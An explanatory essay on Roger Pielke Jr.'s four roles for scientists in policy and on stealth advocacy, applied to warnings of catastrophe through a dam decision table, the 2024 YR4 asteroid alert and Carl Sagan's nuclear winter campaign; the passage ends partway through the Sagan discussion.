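# Issue advocates and honest brokers: the roles of scientists who warn of catastrophe

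## What are the four roles, and what is stealth advocacy?

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., describes four roles that scientists can take in policy and politics. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice of policies, often to a single option. An honest broker (in full, an "honest broker of policy alternatives") clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to others. In the other two roles, scientists keep to facts. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in how people use them, and a science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions without saying what they should prefer.

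The typology applies to any scientist who speaks to governments, but it raises particular difficulties for those who warn of catastrophe. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations showing that smoke from a nuclear war could cause severe cooling, known as nuclear winter, and Sagan went on to argue for cuts in nuclear arsenals. Some researchers who study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm now lobby for particular laws or treaties. Critics say that such advocacy makes the findings less sound and that it makes people less ready to believe them, though either complaint could be true without the other.

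### The problem Pielke addressed

Pielke has degrees in mathematics, public policy and political science, and taught at the University of Colorado Boulder from 2001 to 2024. He is now a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, according to his biographical page (2025). He has both studied disputes over climate science and taken part in them. In a column collected in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015), for instance, he argued that research did not support blaming global warming for the rising cost of weather disasters.

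One of the quarrels behind *The Honest Broker* concerned *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg disputed much of the prevailing pessimism about the environment. Many scientists joined environmental groups in a campaign against Lomborg, his book and its publisher. In *When Scientists Politicize Science* (2006), Pielke called this campaign unprecedented. *Scientific American* ran a series of rebuttals under the heading "Science Defends Itself from The Skeptical Environmentalist". According to *Devaluing Science*, a review of *The Honest Broker* by the law professor Jonathan Adler (2007), Pielke thought an accurate heading would have described one political perspective defending itself against another's agenda, and would have carried far less authority. On this view, both camps were arguing about environmental policy while they talked about data.

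In the book's second chapter, *The big picture, science, and democracy*, Pielke makes the general claim that science can settle a political conflict directly only in the simplest decisions. In harder ones, he argues, people who look to science for a consensus may fail to reach one and also undermine what science could have contributed. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science works in society, had long made similar arguments, and he expected many of them to find his own familiar. Most of the scientists he worked with had never come across these arguments.

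### Two views of science and two views of democracy

The four roles come from a two-by-two table, with a scientist's beliefs about science on one axis and their beliefs about democracy on the other.

The linear model of science is the view that facts come first and that agreement on them should settle policy. Taylor Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, finds this view in the call to "follow the science" in debates over vaccine mandates or bans on fossil-fuel vehicles. The model also covers how research benefits society, which Emilie Crouzat (2014) draws as a reservoir in *The Honest Broker*, a set of French slides on the book. Basic research fills a pool of knowledge, applied research draws on it, and benefits to society follow. Under the stakeholder model, science and its uses cannot be separated so neatly: science relevant to policy is not free of values, and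 users' needs should have some influence on what scientists investigate.

Pielke names the two views of democracy after James Madison, the fourth US president, and E. E. Schattschneider, a twentieth-century political scientist. In Madison's view, interest groups compete in politics, and an expert who joins in lends knowledge to the group they support. In Schattschneider's view, the public chooses among competing options, and experts help by explaining the options and the consequences of each. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, reviewing the book in *American Scientist* (2008), thought "guided democracy" was a better label for this second view, though Pielke does not use the term.

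| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison:** interest groups compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider:** the public chooses among options that experts clarify | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Someone who thinks that science and values mix, and that politics is a contest between groups, has good reason to pick a side and argue for it. Someone who shares that view of science but holds Schattschneider's view of democracy would naturally lay out the options instead. A believer in the linear model who wants to help the public choose will supply facts on request. The pure scientist's place in Madison's row is harder to explain, because a pure scientist joins no group. The role is probably there because such a scientist adds to the reservoir of knowledge and leaves the groups to take what they want from it.

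### The restaurant and the sick child

Pielke introduces the four roles in the book's first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, by imagining that a visitor to your town wants somewhere to eat dinner. As a local, you have the relevant expertise. A pure scientist takes no interest in the visitor's decision and hands over a copy of the US government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. A science arbiter answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. An honest broker provides information on all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor pick.

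Pielke later retold the story at a 2015 talk covered by *The Working Waterfront*, a newspaper in Maine. In this version, the advocate sent him to McDonald's, and he wondered aloud whether that person owned stock in the company or had a nephew working there. The arbiter named three or four places that serve lobster on the water. That answer counts as arbitration, even though it offers several choices, if the visitor asked for lobster by the water, because the arbiter takes the criterion from the decision-maker and reports which places meet it. A broker would also mention restaurants the visitor had not thought to ask about. Pielke usually compares the broker to a travel website such as Expedia.

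Dinner is a low-stakes matter, and in a column of April 2007 Pielke used a harder case. Al Gore, the former US vice president, had told Congress that climate change was like a baby's fever: if the doctor says you need to intervene, you act. Pielke objected that the parents in this analogy have nothing to decide. His own version gives the doctor four ways to behave:

- As a pure scientist, the doctor publishes a study showing that ibuprofen reduces fevers, which the parents may or may not find.
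- As an arbiter, the doctor answers their question about the risks and benefits of ibuprofen compared with acetaminophen.
- As an advocate, the doctor hands them a packet and tells them to give it to the child.
- As a broker, the doctor explains the possible treatments, from waiting to various medicines, with the likely consequences of each.

None of these roles is always right. Parents with time to think may want to question the doctor or hear all the treatment options. If their child is dangerously ill and every minute counts, they may hand the decisions over to the doctor.

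The arbiter is the easiest role to find outside the parable. Pielke gives the example of the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, and in an interview published by the University of Colorado (2023) he cited vaccine approval as arbitration that the system generally does well. The same interview includes "vaccinate your children" as an example of advocacy.

### Stealth issue advocacy

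Pielke adds a fifth figure outside the table, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter and presenting the argument as science alone. Suppose the doctor who compares two fever medicines received $50,000 last year from a company that sells one of them, or belongs to a religious organisation that promotes treating sick children without medicine. The doctor becomes a stealth advocate only if the money or membership leads them to narrow the parents' choice while appearing to give only technical advice.

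Political cases of stealth advocacy rarely involve payment. Adler gives the example of the American debate over research on embryonic stem cells. Supporters stress the medical advances that the research might bring, opponents stress the promise of stem cells from other sources, and both cite studies. But they disagree about the moral status of the embryo, which no study can determine. In the climate debate, many opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, cited the uncertainty of climate forecasts when, in Pielke's view, they really objected to the balance of costs and benefits. Some supporters overstated the certainty of the forecasts to promote the treaty. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that Pielke also accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that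 assesses climate research, of stealth advocacy.

Pielke thinks stealth advocacy does more damage than open advocacy. When a scientist presents a policy as a finding, the values behind it are hidden, so an opponent of the policy has to attack the finding. The political dispute then becomes a dispute about the science, in which each side collects its own experts and treats every error by the other as a political victory. Policies that neither side is promoting get ignored. Pielke warns that the public may come to see scientific conclusions as an extension of scientists' political beliefs, and that science will then count for less even in decisions where it could have helped. He compares this to the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, when officials used intelligence as advocacy and, by overselling it, discredited the agencies they would need to rely on later.

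The earlier steps are matters of logic. People can't choose a policy from facts alone, so a policy dispute argued only in facts will miss the values it is really about. The last step is a prediction about public trust, and it needs its own evidence.

Adler accepts most of this but thinks Pielke attributes too much of it to scientists' choices. Some laws reward the behaviour. Under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant endangers public health obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate it, whether or not the prescribed measures are sensible. This gives groups that care about the regulation a strong reason to fight over the finding. Pielke himself observes that politicians gain too, because a large research programme that promises answers lets them put off an unpopular decision.

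*Five Modes of Science Engagement* (Pielke, 2015) leaves unclear whether stealth advocacy requires an intention to deceive. Pielke describes the stealth advocate as someone who seeks to hide advocacy behind science, but later writes that the expert's intent "really doesn't matter". His example is a lunch with members of the US National Academy of Sciences who told him they only wanted to improve public understanding of their subject. He replies that on an issue that is already deeply political, one side or the other will seize on any scientific statement made without its political context, and the result is stealth advocacy. For the same reason, he refuses to add "science communicator" to the list of roles.

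The wider version of the idea is too broad. If use by opponents or allies were enough to make a scientist a stealth advocate, the term would cover anyone who reported a relevant fact during a heated debate. It would no longer separate the scientist who presents a policy as fact from the scientist whose results are inconvenient to somebody. It is more useful to apply the term only to statements that contain a recommendation, whether or not the scientist intended one, since a scientist can slip a recommendation into a factual claim without noticing.

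### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Pielke thinks the role that suits a scientist depends on the kind of decision being made. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in the fourth chapter, *Values*. You are in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone calls out that a tornado is approaching, and the group must decide whether to shelter in the basement. Everybody wants to survive, so the open questions are factual: where the tornado is, how fast it is moving, and how strong it is. Good information will probably bring the group to a decision.

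Now the same people in the same room have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. The question is still "What should we do?", but no amount of new data would bring the two sides together. Facts about fetal development or the safety of procedures are relevant, and each side will use the ones that help it. The economist David Pannell, in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts between the two situations. In tornado politics people use information to evaluate their options and want comprehensive analysis, whereas in abortion politics they use it to justify positions they already hold, so they want selective analysis. Pielke does not rank one kind of politics above the other. The difference comes from the issues themselves, and problems arise when scientists treat a case of abortion politics as if it were tornado politics.

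The rule depends on uncertainty as well as values. Pielke uses "uncertainty" to mean that more than one outcome is possible in a given situation. Research does not always reduce it, because some of it comes from chance and new knowledge often raises questions that nobody had thought to ask. Pielke reserves the roles of pure scientist and arbiter for cases where people broadly share the relevant values and the uncertainty is manageable. He recommends advocacy or brokering where values conflict or the science is in dispute, which he thinks is the case for most political issues.

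Crouzat's slides turn the rule into a short decision tree. The first branch depends on whether the decision combines agreement on values with low uncertainty. If it does, a scientist with a connection to the policy process is an arbiter, and one without is a pure scientist. If it does not, a scientist who wants to restrict the range of choice is an advocate, and one who doesn't is a broker. The first branch matches the columns of the table, because the linear model works only where values are shared and facts are reasonably firm.

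Tornado politics, as Pielke defines it, requires both conditions. Fifty people who all want to live but can't agree on how to read their only radar image are no longer in it. They may disagree about how much trouble to take over a danger that might not arrive, and a forecaster who tells them to run for the basement has made part of that judgement for them.

### What Pielke does not claim

Pielke asks scientists to say when they are acting as advocates, and he calls all four roles "critically important and necessary in a functioning democracy". Readers often take the book as an attack on scientists who campaign, and Kevin Curry and Susan Clark corrected two earlier reviewers on this point in a review that Pielke excerpted on his blog in 2009. The book's ninth chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, says issue advocates have a noble role. Pielke has described himself as a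 strong advocate of a carbon tax and of reform at FIFA, the governing body of world football. In a summary of a lecture in Leipzig, *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, he says that scientists should of course advocate, calls the question of whether they should "trivial", and says that the questions worth asking are why, how and with what consequences.

Pielke is more wary of advocacy by institutions. In 2005, before a G8 summit, eleven national science academies wrote to world leaders calling for specific action on climate change. In a column that July, Pielke gave three reasons for caution. First, politicians consult an academy because they trust it not to bend the science to a political agenda, and an academy that campaigns may lose that trust. Second, an academy that joins one side of an existing argument gives up the chance to propose something new, such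 as the substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals that broke a deadlock over the ozone layer. Third, public money supports many academies, and it is unclear to whom they answer when they take up a cause. He called the letter overt advocacy, so his objections were not about concealment.

The roles are also ideal types, simplified models that real people only approximate. Pielke doubts that the pure scientist exists, because grant-givers expect relevance, except perhaps briefly, when a new graduate student finds someone to pay for research done out of curiosity. One person may hold several roles at once, as Pielke did when he campaigned for a carbon tax while helping a National Research Council committee with arbitration and brokering.

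Brokering is work for groups, because every individual has biases and one person rarely knows everything that matters to a policy question. In a later newsletter series, also titled *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke recommends that legitimate, authoritative committees with good connections to policymakers take on both arbitration and brokering. The book's examples include the US Office of Technology Assessment, which no longer exists, and the United Kingdom's Foresight programme. Curry and Clark complained that Pielke said too little about how such bodies had improved any decision. A broker also has little to add if the advocacy groups on an issue together already cover the full range of choices.

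It is debatable whether the scheme is neutral among the roles. The publisher's description says the book sets out options for scientists rather than prescribing one. But the web guide naturalsciences.ch, from the Swiss academies, says Pielke explicitly argues for the broker's role, and several reviewers read him the same way. Both accounts can be true if his complaint is about numbers. He thinks there are many advocates and few brokers, and he could want more brokers without wanting any particular advocate to stop. Critics doubt that a scientist can be an honest broker at all.

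### A test for statements

The definitions can be applied to a single statement, which is often more practical than classifying a scientist's whole career. A reader can check whether the statement narrows the options, whether the scientist acknowledges this, and whether the scientist states the values behind it.

Reporting that a vaccine prevents a certain share of infections does not narrow the policy options. It is pure science if the scientist simply publishes the figure, and arbitration if a health minister asked for it. Comparing the likely effects of mandates, payments and voluntary campaigns is brokering. Issue advocacy is at its most open when a scientist says, "I think the government should require this vaccine, because I would accept some loss of personal freedom to prevent these deaths." The scientist narrows the options explicitly and names the value behind the choice, so a listener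 who cares more about freedom can see where to disagree. A scientist who says "The science tells us to require this vaccine" is a stealth advocate, recommending the same policy but presenting it as a scientific finding.

Many real statements meet the second condition but fail the third. Dotson's example of an issue advocate is the climate scientist James Hansen, who holds that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. This is clearly a recommendation. But "requires" depends on an unstated judgement about the cost and risk of nuclear power compared with the alternatives, and two people who accept all of Hansen's climate data could still disagree about that judgement.

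## Does a warning of catastrophe already recommend a policy?

Hansen's statement about nuclear energy names a policy, but many warnings don't. Suppose an engineer inspects a dam above a town and calculates a 10% chance that it will fail. The engineer can report a finding by giving the figure, raise an alarm by telling the town council that the danger deserves its attention, or recommend a policy by telling the council to drain the reservoir. A listener may hear all three in the sentence "The dam could fail and kill thousands."

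A warning is easily confused with a recommendation because the word "warn" has two uses, as the philosopher John Searle points out in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" describes a situation, while "I warn you to stay away from my wife" directs the hearer to do something. A single warning can do both. The one about the bull usually does, because anyone standing in the field will run without further advice. But the decision to run also depends on assumptions that the warning doesn't state. The runner doesn't want to be gored, thinks running will help, and gives up very little by running.

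### An asteroid alarm without a recommendation

An institution can warn of a catastrophe without recommending a policy. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of astronomers, notified the United Nations about an asteroid 40 to 90 metres across. In its notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the network put the chance of a collision at 1.3% and said that blast damage could reach 50 km from the impact site. It added that further observation would probably bring the chance back below 1%, but it did not recommend a response. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near earth asteroids*, no asteroid had met the criteria for such a notice since the UN resolution on the subject in 2015.

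Another body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), develops the options for responding. Statements on its web page, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, report that it met on 31 January and again on 5 February, when the chance of impact had risen to 1.6%, and concluded that it was too early to recommend any mission. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. By the time IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) six days later, new observations had lowered it to 0.004%.

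This alarm still rested on a value judgement, though the astronomers had made it in advance. They had agreed to issue a warning for any object larger than about 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. A summary of a February meeting, published by IAWN (2025), also gives an agreed threshold of 10% for planning on the ground. Orbital mechanics doesn't determine the 1% figure, and more cautious people might have chosen 0.1%. But the astronomers had set the 1% threshold before this object was discovered, so nobody could easily accuse them of choosing it to promote a favourite mission.

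Most scientists who raise an alarm have no such threshold to rely on. In *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (2023), the philosopher Joe Roussos argues that raising an issue presumably always involves a value judgement. A climate scientist must show that greenhouse gases cause warming and also judge that the warming will do harm. Daniel Sarewitz (2004), who studies science policy, makes a similar point about the idea that environmental disputes begin when researchers identify a problem. He argues that researchers must already have values and interests to see something as a problem. Philosophers also argue that the scientific finding itself involves values, because a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it (the issue of inductive risk).

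Whether scientists give a warning also depends on their attitudes to uncertainty. Roussos notes that two scientists may agree on every fact about a danger, yet only one may feel concerned enough to speak. The public will then hear more from the worried one. Even so, a scientist who raises an alarm is judging only that an outcome would be bad and is likely enough to deserve attention. That judgement leaves open what anyone should give up to avoid the outcome.

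### Where an alarm comes in policymaking

Roussos uses the policy cycle, a common model that divides policymaking into six stages. A problem emerges and then reaches the political agenda. Officials and their advisers formulate options, a government chooses among them, officials carry out the decision, and someone evaluates the results. Real policymaking is messier, as Roussos says, but the order matters here because Pielke distinguishes advocates from brokers by what each does to the range of options, and there may be no options yet when a scientist first raises an alarm.

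Roussos tries each of Pielke's roles at this early stage. The pure scientist publishes in a journal and trusts that important results will filter through to the public. The arbiter has nothing to do, because a minister who has never heard of a danger can't ask about it. An honest broker of problems would have to draw attention to global warming, global poverty and every other problem that might deserve a place on the agenda, but a climate scientist has no special authority on poverty. The issue advocate's role carries over most closely, to a scientist who campaigns for a problem to receive attention. Roussos contrasts the slogan "The world is warming—take action!" with "Implement a carbon tax!" The same person may use both, but the first doesn't imply the second, and he thinks the first raises none of Pielke's worries about advocacy.

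So raising an alarm fits none of the four roles neatly. Someone who raises one campaigns like an issue advocate but does not narrow the choice between policies. A scientist who stays strictly within the pure scientist's role raises no alarm. In *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2020) imagines what might have happened if the chemists who predicted the loss of the ozone layer had only published papers. In her scenario, doctors notice a surge in skin cancer and cataracts decades later, farmers lose crops and livestock, and a commission searching old journals finds the explanation too late to act on it. Oreskes concludes that scientists have a "sentinel" duty to warn of threats that ordinary people could not otherwise discover.

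Roussos's first slogan goes slightly further than he acknowledges. Unlike "look into this", "take action" rules out leaving things alone, which is also a policy and sometimes the best one. The stages can also overlap. If the council is due to vote next week on draining the reservoir, an engineer who raises an alarm will help the people who want to drain it, even without mentioning the vote. The engineer can foresee this effect and may want to think about it. But the alarm gives no reason to prefer draining the reservoir to strengthening the dam.

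### From a finding to a policy

To get from "this could kill very many people" to "adopt policy P", a scientist needs further claims. Roussos, summarising Liora Salter's work on regulatory standards, describes moral considerations as a necessary bridge between research findings and the policy a scientist advocates. Moral claims are only part of what is missing, however. The bridging premises concern:

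- how bad the outcome would be, compared with other things people care about
- whether P would reduce the risk, and by how much
- what P costs, and who pays
- what dangers P creates
- which alternatives exist, and whether any of them is better than P.

Only the first is mainly about values. The rest are largely factual, but they involve different facts from the original finding, often from another field. An engineer who understands the dam may know little about what farmers would lose without the reservoir. Oreskes uses the term "proximate expertise" for questions close enough to a scientist's own work to answer with authority. As a geochemist, she feels able to discuss storing carbon dioxide underground, but she refers questions about carbon pricing to others. She thinks scientists should warn freely but be restrained about solutions.

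The ozone case tests this advice. Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who made the prediction, thought the cause made the remedy obvious: control the chemicals that were destroying the ozone. Knowing the cause gave him good grounds for thinking that the policy would work, but not for judging what it would cost. Substitutes for the chemicals later made the policy cheaper, though the chemistry of the ozone layer had not changed. Pielke notes that the substitutes broke the deadlock over regulation partly by winning industry's support.

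The quarrel over Lomborg's book shows that scientific findings and policy positions can be only loosely connected. According to Pielke, Lomborg and his critics largely agreed about climate science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, while on forests they disagreed about the science but agreed about what to do.

In *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010) argues that Pielke overstates the gap between findings and policies. Pielke had accused Hansen and another climate scientist, Stephen Schneider, of mixing advocacy with objective science. Betz accepts that no recommendation follows from facts alone, a point he traces to David Hume, but he thinks findings can support a policy without proving it. If a chemist reports that a substance is highly toxic, we have a strong reason not to eat it, even if the chemist doesn't state that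 dying is bad. Similarly, Betz reads Hansen and Schneider as believing that emissions could cause immense harm and that people can avoid it at reasonable cost, and as assuming that most of their fellow citizens would want to.

Betz is right that leaving out a premise everyone accepts deceives nobody. But "reasonable cost" is a different kind of premise from "dying is bad". He calls it an empirical result. An economist can estimate the cost of cutting emissions, but whether that cost is reasonable also depends on what else people could do with the money. Betz also grants that people differ in how much they care about suffering that is distant in time or place, and in how they treat unlikely outcomes. Such disagreements affect almost any policy for preventing a catastrophe.

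### The dam as a decision table

Roussos organises these premises with a decision table, a basic tool of decision theory. Each row is an option, each column a possible state of the world, and each cell gives the consequence of that option in that state. To compare the options, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each consequence by the probability of its state and adds the results across each row. The sum is the option's expected value, or expected loss if the values are losses.

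His main example is the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from floods. Suppose scientists warn that a sea-level rise of more than 30 cm would make the Barrier unsafe. An alarm like this comes when the planner's table has only one completed row, "do nothing", with blank rows beneath it. Engineers then propose one replacement that can cope with a rise of up to 70 cm and a more expensive one that can cope with more. The planner has to redraw the columns, because it now matters whether the sea will rise by more than 70 cm.

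In the invented case of the dam, the council can do nothing, drain the reservoir, or reinforce the dam. Draining the reservoir costs 120 and removes the risk. Reinforcing the dam costs 30 and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 5%. A failure would cause a loss of 1,000, in units that combine deaths and damage.

| | Dam would hold anyway (90%) | Dam would fail unless reinforced (5%) | Dam would fail even if reinforced (5%) | Expected loss |
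|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| **Drain** | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| **Reinforce** | 30 | 30 | 1,030 | 80 |

Reinforcing the dam has a certain cost of 30 plus a 5% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected loss is 80. A council that wants the lowest expected loss will therefore reinforce the dam. Even with a 10% chance of disaster, draining the reservoir has a higher expected loss than doing nothing.

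The best option changes if the council gives the loss more weight, or if the engineer revises the probability:

| Expected loss | 10% chance, loss of 1,000 | 10% chance, loss of 3,000 | 2% chance, loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 100 | 300 | 20 |
| **Drain** | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| **Reinforce** | **80** | 180 | 40 |
| **Best option** | Reinforce | Drain | Do nothing |

In the middle column, someone who accepts the same finding from the engineer but thinks the deaths matter three times as much should drain the reservoir. In the last column, the values are the same but the finding is different (reinforcing also halves the smaller risk, from 2% to 1%), so the council should do nothing.

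Let *E* be the expected loss from doing nothing, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the loss. Reinforcing then has an expected loss of 30 + *E*/2, and draining always costs 120. In general, doing nothing is best when *E* is below 60, reinforcing is best between 60 and 180, and draining is best above 180.

The other premises matter as much. If reinforcement removed only a tenth of the original risk, its expected loss would be 30 + 90 = 120, and doing nothing would be the best option. If somebody then suggested lowering the water level, which would cost 40 and cut the chance of failure to 2%, the expected loss would be 40 + 20 = 60. This new option would be better than all the others, even though the engineer's original figure of 10% would still be correct.

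Even choosing to compare expected losses involves a value judgement. Reinforcing leaves a 5% chance of losing 1,030, while draining can't lose more than 120. A council that cares most about avoiding the worst outcome could reasonably drain the reservoir on the original figures. Roussos gives the example of a person who prefers a guaranteed $10 to an even chance of $20 or nothing. He counts such caution as a value rather than a belief, and notes that ethicists disagree about how cautious a government should be on behalf of a whole population.

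### Shared ends and disputed means

Catastrophe might seem a special case because nobody wants the dam to burst. Perhaps a warning about it belongs to tornado politics, where people already share an aim.

People who agree on an aim may still have to choose how to achieve it. In David Pannell's version of the tornado story, you can shelter in the basement and be fairly safe, or try to reach a distant shelter where you would be completely safe. If the tornado catches you on the way, you will probably die. Someone who cares only about survival can't choose between these options knowing only that a tornado is coming, though a good forecast of its path and timing could settle the choice.

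Better forecasts help less when a policy protects some people at the expense of others. Roussos describes a plan to save a village from flooding by diverting the water onto nearby farmland. Everyone may want the village to survive, but the farmers would lose crops and livestock. Scientists who first present the problem as a danger to the village may overlook those losses. Similarly, the cost of 120 for draining the reservoir could fall entirely on people who depend on it for irrigation and live far from the dam.

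In February 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) discussed restrictions on international travel and on movement within the country. Its minutes describe such measures as "draconian", and the committee left them out of its early consideration. From mid-March, the government closed schools and then imposed a lockdown. Roussos thinks the committee made its judgement partly because it predicted that the British public would not tolerate the restrictions, and partly because its members felt they were unacceptable. Evidence could bear on the prediction, though perhaps not evidence that epidemiologists and doctors were best placed to assess. Whether the restrictions were acceptable in a democracy was not a scientific question. Roussos suspects that the members did not notice they were making a value judgement, and calls this subconscious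 issue advocacy.

His account of what the members felt is a guess, but the minutes show that the advice contained value-laden language despite a shared wish to avoid mass deaths. Here the scientists' judgement counted against drastic action, whereas critics of scientists who warn of catastrophe usually fear that such judgements will favour it.

### When one option is clearly best

A strong reply is that although a recommendation always needs bridging premises, for some dangers one option beats the others under almost any values. Suppose that reinforcing the dam costs 1 and removes 99% of the risk, and the chance of failure is still 10%. Reinforcing is then the best option for anyone who values the loss at between about 10 and 119,000. With the original figures, it was best only between 600 and 1,800. An engineer who says "reinforce the dam" in the cheaper case has made a recommendation, but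 people with very different values would accept it.

Betz's poison is a case like this, because people give up almost nothing by leaving it alone. Continuing to watch the asteroid was probably another, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and more observations would help regardless of people's views on deflection missions. When Sagan called his policy conclusion from nuclear winter "inescapable", he was claiming that this was also such a case. That claim would need the same sort of check across different values and estimates of cost.

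People agree in these cases because the remedy is cheap and effective, not because the disaster is large. Someone could instead argue from size alone that if the loss is large enough, the cost of preventing it hardly matters, and the council should choose whatever reduces the risk most. This argument works with the original figures, because draining the reservoir is the best option for any loss above 1,800.

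But the argument assumes that draining is safe. Suppose draining the reservoir carries a 6% chance of causing the same collapse. Reinforcing leaves a 5% chance and costs less, so it is the better choice however large the loss. The larger the possible loss, the less a policy's financial cost matters compared with any chance that the policy will itself cause a catastrophe. A scientist who argues for a drastic policy because the stakes are enormous therefore has to show that the policy does not carry a comparable danger of its own.

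## Which role did Carl Sagan play in the nuclear winter debate?

In the last months of 1983, Sagan warned of nuclear winter and recommended a drastic policy to prevent it. His role changed with his audience, which was first newspaper readers, then a scientific conference, and then the readers of a foreign policy journal.

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities and forests would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, as would fine dust from explosions at ground level. This would warm the air there and leave the surface cold and dark. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then calculated how far temperatures would fall. Sagan, Pollack and Toon had already studied how a dust storm cooled the surface of Mars, and had used their findings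 to estimate the cooling after volcanic eruptions on Earth.

The group modelled several dozen possible wars. Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons, where one megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. In that case, temperatures inland fell to −25°C and stayed below freezing for months. A 100-megaton war fought entirely against cities caused almost as severe a cooling. Sagan went on to propose a climatic threshold of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, an idea that later researchers qualified or rejected. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads at the time, designed for targets in the other side's homeland.

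### The campaign of 1983

The findings reached the public in this order:

- **22–26 April:** Almost 100 scientists reviewed the work at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A group of 40 biologists also met that month to assess what the cooling would do to living things.
- **30 October:** *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, published an article by Sagan. It went to more than 10 million Americans.
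- **31 October–1 November:** Sagan and the ecologist Paul Ehrlich presented the findings at a conference in Washington.
- **Winter 1983/84 issue:** *Foreign Affairs* published Sagan's article on what the findings meant for policy, which he wrote while the scientific paper was still in press.
- **23 December:** *Science* published the TTAPS paper, along with a paper on the biological effects by Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 colleagues.

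The public therefore heard about nuclear winter nearly eight weeks before most scientists could read the paper. Critics objected to the publicity, and *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason, raised the suspicion of "disguised political purposes".

Sagan had political purposes and made little effort to disguise them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he had helped write the passage on nuclear arms control in President Jimmy Carter's farewell address. In the early 1980s he told colleagues who were planning a space probe that he would be busy for a year or so with "saving the world from nuclear holocaust". Holding such views didn't make him a stealth advocate. But he wanted arms control before he had the TTAPS results, so those results can't have been his only reason for wanting it.

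### The alarm in *Parade*

Sagan's *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), is mostly an alarm of the kind the dam engineer might give the town council. Sagan explains how the cooling would happen, describes the famine that would follow, and warns that humans might become extinct. He ends by telling readers that people can protect civilisation if they choose to, and that no issue is more urgent. He doesn't mention a treaty or say how many warheads anyone should scrap.

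He also admits that his group may have left out something important and that the real effects could be milder. He then asks whether it is more conservative, when billions of lives are at stake, to assume that things will turn out better or worse than calculated. Sagan makes his own answer to this question of values fairly clear, but he does pose it to the reader.

Sagan points out that the superpowers have more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, while the world has fewer than 3,000 cities with populations of 100,000 or more, and few important targets lie far from cities. He concludes that there are "vastly more nuclear weapons than are needed for any plausible deterrence". Anyone can check the number of cities, but the number of weapons needed to deter an enemy depends on how many would survive a surprise attack, how many of those would reach their targets, and how much destruction the enemy's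 leaders would be willing to risk. A military strategist could disagree with Sagan about any of these while accepting everything he says about the atmosphere.

Under the three-part test, that sentence comes close to stealth advocacy. It narrows the options, because a reader who accepts it has little reason to support keeping the arsenals at their existing size. Sagan also presents it as the result of simple arithmetic. The rest of the article leaves the choice of policy open.

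### A conference that excluded policy

The Washington conference opened the next day in a hotel, in front of many television cameras. The organisers wanted to reach public officials, business executives and environmentalists as well as scientists, and they arranged a television link with scientists in Moscow. But they restricted the discussion to science. Brian Martin, who studies the social side of scientific controversies, writes in *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) that the steering committee thought discussing nuclear strategy and the social and political implications "would detract from the central scientific message".

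Martin thinks the restriction protected the scientists' credibility. Few people could challenge them about the atmosphere, but on nuclear policy they would have faced strategists with long experience and access to secret information. A more charitable explanation is that the organisers wanted speakers to keep to what they knew. Both explanations could be true, since experts who stay within their field are more reliable and harder to attack.

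The restriction soon caused difficulty. Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, asked Sagan about a first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. He wanted to know whether a successful one would be suicide for the attacker, and so whether the danger would deter anyone from trying it. Sagan apologised and said he had to treat this as a policy area, which he didn't want to discuss at length. But he added that an attacker would have to exceed the nuclear winter threshold to be sure of destroying all the major fixed targets. Nader told him he was drawing too fine a line, and asked again. Sagan answered that if "Nation A" launched an effective first strike against "Nation B", there was an excellent chance that Nation A had committed suicide, even if Nation B did nothing in return.

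Martin asks whether Sagan would have crossed into policy if he had written "the United States" and "the Soviet Union" instead of using letters. The choice makes no difference to the answer. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan made the same claim in almost the same words and listed it first among the implications for nuclear strategy.

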